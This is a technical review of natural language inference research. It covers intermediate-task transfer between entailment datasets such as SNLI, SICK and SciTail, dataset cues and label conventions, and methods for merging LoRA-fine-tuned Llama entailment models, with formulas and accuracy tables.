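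An intermediate task can help even when the model learns nothing from it. WNLI has 634 examples about what a pronoun refers to, and BERT scored 45% on it, worse than guessing between its two labels. Yet training on WNLI first raised SciTail accuracy to 67.9% in one set of runs and 78.5% in another, probably because any earlier fine-tuning can make BERT easier to train. The differences nearly disappear when BERT is trained on all of the target's training pairs. Training on MultiNLI first then adds 0.5 points on SNLI and 1.7 on SciTail.

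SICK is a good intermediate task despite its small size. In *What to Pre-Train on?*, Poth, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2021) trained adapters, which are small sets of new weights inside a frozen RoBERTa, first on one of 42 intermediate tasks and then on up to 1,000 examples of a target task. On RTE, accuracy was 65.6% without an intermediate task, 73.9% after SciTail, 75.0% after SICK, 76.4% after SNLI and 83.5% after MultiNLI.

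SICK gave better results than SNLI on ten of the 11 targets. SNLI sharply lowered scores on some targets unrelated to entailment. On a task of finding names in text, the score fell from 85.7 to 32.3 after SNLI, but only to 85.5 after SICK. SICK never lowered a score by more than 0.7 points. The SNLI adapter had far more training, so it may have moved further from a state that suited other tasks.

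Choosing an intermediate task is generally risky. In Poth and colleagues' experiments with RoBERTa, 53% of the combinations of intermediate and target tasks improved the target score and 44% lowered it. According to *Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning with Pretrained Models for Natural Language Understanding* (2020), small target datasets gain most, and the size of the intermediate dataset has no consistent effect. QQP made every target in the 2020 study worse, although it was the best preparation for SciTail in Vu and colleagues' experiments.

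### Experiments with large language models

Recent work on LLMs comes close to this kind of test but usually leaves out a step. *Self-Rationalization in the Wild* (2025) fine-tuned some 700 models on 1 to 128 examples from the source datasets, one of them a version of SNLI with written explanations, but did not vary the number of target examples.

Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 3.2 3B on 10,000 examples of one task and tested it on others, again with no target training. After training on MultiNLI, its accuracy on the paraphrase dataset PAWS rose from 46.3% to 57.7%. Training on film reviews, which doesn't involve comparing sentences, raised it to 55.4%. Most of the gain from MultiNLI therefore probably comes from learning to give a short answer in the right form, or from a change in which answer the model gives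 more often.

The mix of labels in the source dataset also affects accuracy on the target. When Krishna and colleagues raised the share of negative examples in a set of product reviews from about 20% to 50%, the resulting model's accuracy on film reviews fell from 77.2% to 57.8%. A model fine-tuned on SICK, where most pairs are neutral, could similarly learn to favor "neutral" regardless of the sentences.

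Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, instead added between 0 and 15 SciTail examples to the prompts of five small instruction-tuned models. Accuracy hardly changed for Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, but it improved for the two smallest models, Phi-4-Mini and Llama 3.2. With a single example, accuracy for most models depended on that example's label, and an entailed pair worked best. One pair can't reveal a regularity in the dataset, so the example must have changed how readily these models gave each answer.

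Stacey and colleagues' GPT-4o-mini, which did worse on SciTail after training on SNLI, would be a good model for the full test. If training it on a few dozen SciTail pairs restored the lost accuracy, and the same pairs helped little when used to train the model without SNLI, then SNLI would seem to have changed how the model used the labels without removing its ability to judge whether a premise supports a hypothesis.

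### A missing convention or a new cue

A fast gain from a few target pairs is usually a sign that the model could already do the task and needed only to learn what the labels meant. The same pairs can also teach it the target's cues. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, found cases that look like each. They trained two older networks on MultiNLI, then on a few examples from a harder test set, and measured accuracy on both datasets again. They interpret the results as follows:

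| Accuracy on the new dataset | Accuracy on the original dataset | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises close to the original level | Unchanged | The original training data lacked such examples |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The model can't handle the new examples |
| Rises or not | Falls | The two datasets conflict, for example in their cues or label shares |

One test set adds the meaningless phrase "and false is not true" to each hypothesis. After training on 100 such examples, ESIM recovered over 90% of the accuracy it had lost and did no worse on MultiNLI, so it had only needed to learn to ignore the phrase.

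On a test of reasoning about numbers, 100 examples were again enough for ESIM to recover completely, but its MultiNLI accuracy fell substantially. ESIM almost certainly didn't learn arithmetic from 100 pairs. In 35% of the test set, the hypothesis contains "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those pairs are neutral. Three simple rules of this kind label more than 80% of the dataset correctly. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) reports a similar trade-off for RoBERTa on inferences from tables, where training on 100 to 300 altered examples improved accuracy on altered pairs but reduced it on the original test sets.

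If a model trained on SNLI is then trained a little on SICK, retesting it on SNLI would not show whether it learned SICK's cues or SICK's convention, because either could lower its SNLI score. A model that follows SICK's convention allows that the two sentences may describe different men, so it will get SNLI's contradictions wrong.

A better control is to choose the target pairs so that the cue is useless. For SICK, the researcher would train one copy of the SNLI model on a random sample and another on a balanced sample of the same size. In the balanced sample, each label is equally common, and negation occurs equally often with "neutral" and "contradiction". The copy trained on it can learn SICK's convention, but it can't learn that "not" predicts contradiction or that "neutral" is the safest guess. If this copy gains as much as the one trained on the random sample, the negation cue can't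 explain the gain.

The most informative test pairs are those with a negation. Judging by the proportions in SICK's trial data, roughly 400 of these are neutral and 600 are contradictions. A model that has learned only the cue will improve on the contradictions and get worse on the neutral pairs, while one that has learned the convention should improve on the neutral pairs and still label most of the contradictions correctly.

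The model could still use word overlap to separate the two groups, since a sentence and its exact negation share nearly all their words. The researcher should therefore train a second classifier on the same target pairs, with only word overlap and negation as features, and count only the full model's improvement over that classifier's score as evidence of inference.

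## Merging models fine-tuned on different entailment datasets

Model merging is an alternative to training one model on several datasets in turn. Researchers fine-tune a separate model on each dataset, then combine the models' weights mathematically. Stoica, Ramesh and colleagues introduced a test of merging with entailment datasets in *Model Merging with SVD to Tie the Knots* (2024). They used LoRA to fine-tune six copies of Llama 3 8B, each on a different dataset: SNLI, SICK, SciTail, MultiNLI, RTE or QNLI. (QNLI pairs a question with a sentence from Wikipedia and labels whether the sentence answers the question.) They then merged the six models into one and tested it on all six datasets. Later papers have used the same test, often with the fine-tuned models the team released.

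### Adding up weight changes

Let *W*₀ be one of the base model's weight matrices, and *W*ᵢ the same matrix after fine-tuning on dataset *i*. The weight change is

Δ*W*ᵢ = *W*ᵢ − *W*₀

LoRA represents each weight change as the product of two thin matrices, Δ*W*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ*A*ᵢ. In this test, *B*ᵢ has 16 columns and *A*ᵢ has 16 rows. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, this reduces the number of trained weights from 16.8 million to 131,072.

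The simplest merging method, task arithmetic, adds a scaled sum of the changes to the base model:

*W*(merged) = *W*₀ + α(Δ*W*₁ + Δ*W*₂ + … + Δ*W*₆)

With α = 1/6, task arithmetic gives the plain average of the six models. Stoica and colleagues tried values of α from 0.1 to 1.0 and kept the one that worked best on held-out pairs. The method needs no further training, but choosing α takes some labelled data from every dataset.

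Adding the changes works only if they don't cancel out. Stoica and colleagues illustrate this with two tiny networks that output *w*₂ × max(0, *w*₁*x*). Both have *w*₂ = 1, but *w*₁ is 1 in the first and −1 in the second, so the first gives a positive output only when *x* is positive, and the second only when *x* is negative. If both networks' weights started at zero, adding their changes makes *w*₁ zero, so the merged network outputs 0 for every *x* and can't do either task.

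It is also important to multiply *B* and *A* before adding. Adding them separately for two models gives

(*B*₁ + *B*₂)(*A*₁ + *A*₂) = *B*₁*A*₁ + *B*₂*A*₂ + *B*₁*A*₂ + *B*₂*A*₁

The last two terms combine halves of different models that never trained together.

### KnOTS

In experiments with image models, Stoica and colleagues found that the weight changes from LoRA respond to the same input much less similarly than those from full fine-tuning. They suspected that this makes LoRA models harder to merge, and designed KnOTS to align the changes first. KnOTS places the six changes side by side and applies a singular value decomposition, which rewrites a matrix as a product of three simpler ones:

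[Δ*W*₁, Δ*W*₂, …, Δ*W*₆] = *U S* [*V*₁ᵀ, *V*₂ᵀ, …, *V*₆ᵀ]

The columns of *U* are directions in the layer's output, and *S* holds the strength of each direction. All six models share *U* and *S*. Only *V*ᵢ, which describes how model *i* uses the directions, differs between them. KnOTS merges the *V*ᵢ and then rebuilds the weight change:

Δ*W*(merged) = *U S V*(merged)ᵀ

If the merging rule is a scaled sum, the alignment makes no difference, because

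*U S* (α*V*₁ᵀ + … + α*V*₆ᵀ) = α(Δ*W*₁ + … + Δ*W*₆)

KnOTS therefore changes the result only when the merging rule treats some entries differently from others. The usual choice is TIES, which sets small entries to zero, finds the dominant sign at each position and averages only the entries with that sign. Suppose that at one position three of the six models have the values 0.5, 0.4 and −0.3, and the other three have values near zero. TIES averages 0.5 and 0.4 and returns 0.45.

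Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) point out in *PGSB* that the result of such a rule depends on the coordinates in which the changes are written. After the decomposition, each row of *V*ᵢᵀ shows how one model uses one shared direction, so opposite signs mean that two models change the output in opposite ways along that direction.

### How researchers test a merged model

Each specialist has its own classifier head, a small final layer that turns the model's internal representation of a pair into three label scores. Stoica and colleagues merge everything except the heads. To test the merged model on a dataset, they attach the head of the specialist trained on that dataset. SciTail, RTE and QNLI have only two labels, so they ignore the third score in both training and testing.

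Buzzega, Salami and colleagues (2025) follow the same procedure in *Rethinking Layer-wise Model Merging through Chain of Merges* and say it allows no task identifiers at test time. The merged weights are the same for every pair, but choosing the right head requires knowing which dataset the pair comes from.

Most papers report normalised accuracy:

normalised accuracy = merged model's accuracy on a dataset / its specialist's accuracy on that dataset

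If the SICK specialist scores 90% and the merged model 81%, the normalised accuracy is 90%. The weakness of this measure is that it ignores what a model can score without any skill. Always answering "neutral" gets about 57% on SICK, which is a normalised accuracy of 63%. It is more informative to subtract the majority baseline first:

share of the gain kept = (merged − majority) / (specialist − majority)

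For the merged model with 81%, this is 24/33, or 73%.

Buzzega and colleagues also merged six copies of the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, after fine-tuning all of their weights. One merging method, RegMean, had a normalised accuracy of 63.4% on SICK, but the unmodified base model already had 60.4%. The RegMean score therefore doesn't show that the merged model kept nearly two thirds of the specialist's ability.

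### Results on the six datasets

Stoica and colleagues give only averages for the entailment datasets. Task arithmetic had an average normalised accuracy of 90.2%, TIES 90.0% and TIES with KnOTS 92.9%. Later papers give results for each dataset and introduce new methods:

- **DO-Merging**, by Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decouple and Orthogonalize*, separates the length of each column of a weight change from its direction and merges the two separately. The aim is to stop large changes from drowning out small ones.
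- ***Compress then Merge*** first makes the changes more similar in size, then finds a small set of directions that represents all of them. Its result is a single LoRA update, no larger than one of the originals.
- **Chain of Merges**, by Buzzega and colleagues, uses 500 example pairs from each dataset. It goes through the layers in order and chooses merged weights whose outputs are as close as possible to those of the specialists.

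In Chain of Merges, the merged matrix for a layer is the one that minimises

‖*W*(merged)*X*₁ − *W*₁*X*₁‖² + … + ‖*W*(merged)*X*₆ − *W*₆*X*₆‖²

where *X*ᵢ is the input that reaches the layer for pairs from dataset *i*. The full method also weights the datasets and rescales the inputs. RegMean, an older method, minimises the same sum but takes *X*ᵢ from the separate specialists. Chain of Merges recalculates it after merging each layer, so that later layers can adjust to changes in earlier ones.

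The table gives absolute accuracies for Llama 3 8B. The last two rows are calculated from normalised scores.

| Model | SNLI | MultiNLI | SICK | SciTail | QNLI | RTE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41.7% | 34.6% | 55.6% | 60.7% | 51.9% | 42.0% | 47.8% |
| Six specialists | 92.5% | 90.3% | 91.6% | 96.5% | 94.5% | 89.9% | 92.5% |
| Task arithmetic | 86.6% | 86.1% | 80.6% | 93.4% | 64.9% | 89.9% | 83.6% |
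| KnOTS | 88.0% | 86.9% | 83.0% | 93.6% | 67.2% | 89.6% | 84.7% |
| DO-Merging | 89.1% | 88.1% | 83.1% | 94.0% | 77.1% | 91.3% | 87.1% |
| Compress then Merge | 86.0% | 85.0% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 89.0% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Chain of Merges | 92.1% | 88.2% | 91.8% | 96.2% | 94.5% | 91.1% | 92.3% |

The model merged with task arithmetic loses about 30 points on QNLI, 11 on SICK, 6 on SNLI and 3 on SciTail. It keeps roughly 90% of the specialist's gain over the majority baseline on SNLI and SciTail, but only 68% on SICK.

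RTE shows no loss, but its scores are imprecise. Nearly all the published accuracies are multiples of 1/138, so the test set apparently has only 138 pairs, which makes the margin of error about five points. DO-Merging beats the RTE specialist by two pairs.

The large loss on QNLI seems partly specific to the released models. In *Label-Free Cross-Task LoRA Merging with Null-Space Compression*, Lee, Jeong and Yoon (2026) trained their own six specialists and applied LoRA to fewer weight matrices. Task arithmetic then lost 12.5 points on QNLI and 14.7 on SICK, the largest loss of the six. The ranking of methods also changed, with KnOTS and TIES averaging 89.4% normalised accuracy, below task arithmetic's 90.9%. Small differences between merging methods in one paper are therefore weak evidence that one method is better in general.

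The same method can produce different results even with the same specialists. KnOTS scored 67.2% on QNLI in Zheng and colleagues' experiments and about 77% in Buzzega and colleagues' experiments. The choice of settings such as α probably explains much of the difference. When Buzzega and colleagues merged LoRA versions of Llama 3.2 1B by task arithmetic, average normalised accuracy was 70.3% if they chose α with ten labelled pairs per dataset, and 81.1% with 50.

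Chain of Merges does much better than the others, but it also uses more information, since most of them use sentences only to choose settings. With 50 pairs per dataset, Chain of Merges reached a normalised accuracy of 95.3% on Llama 3.2 1B, while fine-tuning the base model on the same pairs reached 65.1%. Most of the merged model's ability must therefore come from the specialists rather than the example pairs. With 500 labelled pairs per dataset, fine-tuning the base model reached about 89%, so merging is most useful when labelled data is scarce.

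### SNLI against SICK

Some merging methods do well on SICK and others on SNLI, but few do well on both. The pattern is clearest in the experiment with the fully fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, for which Buzzega and colleagues report normalised accuracies:

| Method | SNLI | SICK |
|---|---|---|
| Iso-C | 92.4% | 92.8% |
| Task arithmetic | 94.7% | 79.7% |
| TIES | 98.6% | 68.1% |
| RegMean | 100.2% | 63.4% |
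| Chain of Merges | 98.4% | 92.4% |

Iso-C makes all the directions in the merged change equally strong. Buzzega and colleagues tested eight methods besides their own, and among those eight, the better a method did on SNLI, the worse it did on SICK, without exception.

Dataset size may be one reason. SICK has far fewer training pairs than SNLI, so the model fine-tuned on SICK may have changed less during training and have less influence on the sum. Buzzega and colleagues give a similar explanation for RegMean's results. They ran the method on the complete training sets, so the largest datasets dominated its calculation. With Llama 3 8B, using 500 pairs from each dataset instead raised RegMean's average normalised accuracy from 94.8% to 97.3%.

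Size can't be the whole explanation, because RTE has only about 2,500 training pairs, fewer than SICK, and RegMean kept 93.6% of the RTE specialist's accuracy. A merged model can apparently stay accurate on a small dataset that has little influence on its weights, provided that what it learned from the large datasets also works there. This seems to be true of RTE, where training on MultiNLI first helps considerably, but not of SICK, where encoders trained on SNLI or MultiNLI score only about 57%. If the SICK specialist scores around 90%, the 63.4% of its accuracy that RegMean kept is also about 57%. The merged model may therefore have been classifying SICK's pairs much as a model trained only on SNLI and MultiNLI would.

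SNLI's one-photo rule is another likely reason for the conflict, because it led the SNLI specialist to learn different labels from the SICK specialist for many similar pairs. If so, most of the merged model's errors on SICK should be neutral pairs that it labels as contradictions.

### What a good merge shows

A merged model's scores do not measure transfer, because for each test dataset, one of the merged specialists was trained on that dataset. The merged model may have inherited that specialist's cues along with its skill. On SNLI, for example, it could keep a high score partly because it still associates "sleeping" with contradiction.

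The results show that one set of weights can serve datasets with conflicting label conventions. With Chain of Merges, the merged model scores 92.1% on SNLI and 91.8% on SICK, using the same weights for both except in the heads. Each head has about 12,000 weights, in a model of eight billion.

This could work in at least two ways. The shared weights might represent both how far the two sentences conflict and how likely they are to describe the same event. SICK's head could then use the second kind of information, while SNLI's head made little use of it. Alternatively, the shared weights might detect SICK's plain, repetitive sentences and process them differently from the start.

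A researcher could help decide between these explanations by running SICK's pairs through the merged model with SNLI's head attached. If the model called many more neutral pairs contradictions, the convention would seem to depend on the head. If accuracy barely changed, the shared weights themselves would seem to adapt to the dataset. Because the heads were trained separately, swapping them might also lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to conventions. Running SNLI's pairs through MultiNLI's head would give a rough estimate of that loss, since the workers for both datasets had similar instructions.

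Specialists can merge successfully without sharing a general skill of inference, because weight changes that have little to do with each other can also be compatible. In *Preference-Aligned LoRA Merging*, Jeong, Lee and Yoon (2026) pooled the LoRA changes from different tasks and measured how many independent directions remained. The total was about 70% of the sum for the separate tasks, so most of the directions did not overlap. If the same is true of the six entailment specialists, the merged model could contain six largely separate skills.

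Buzzega and colleagues' results for image models also count against the inference from a good merge to a shared skill. They merged models that recognise cars, house numbers, traffic signs, satellite photos and other kinds of image. The table shows how much of the specialists' gain over the base model task arithmetic kept:

| Models | Fine-tuning | Base | Merged | Specialists | Share of the gain kept |
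|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image (ViT-L/14) | All weights | 65.3% | 83.9% | 94.1% | 65% |
| Entailment (Llama 3.2 1B) | All weights | 45.5% | 77.6% | 89.6% | 73% |
| Image (ViT-L/14) | LoRA | 65.3% | 68.6% | 92.3% | 12% |
| Entailment (Llama 3 8B) | LoRA | 47.4% | 83.5% | 92.5% | 80% |

With full fine-tuning, merging works almost as well for these varied image tasks as for entailment. With LoRA, the entailment models merge far better than the image models, perhaps because the entailment tasks are related. But the image and language models also differ in size and design, so this comparison can't show how much a shared skill matters.

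Leaving out one specialist would be a more direct test. A researcher could merge the five specialists other than SICK's, attach SICK's head and test the merged model on SICK. If it does better than the best of the five does alone with the same head, merging has combined knowledge from several datasets into something that also works on a new one. Lee and colleagues ran a similar experiment on image tasks, merging specialists for ten tasks and testing the result on ten others.
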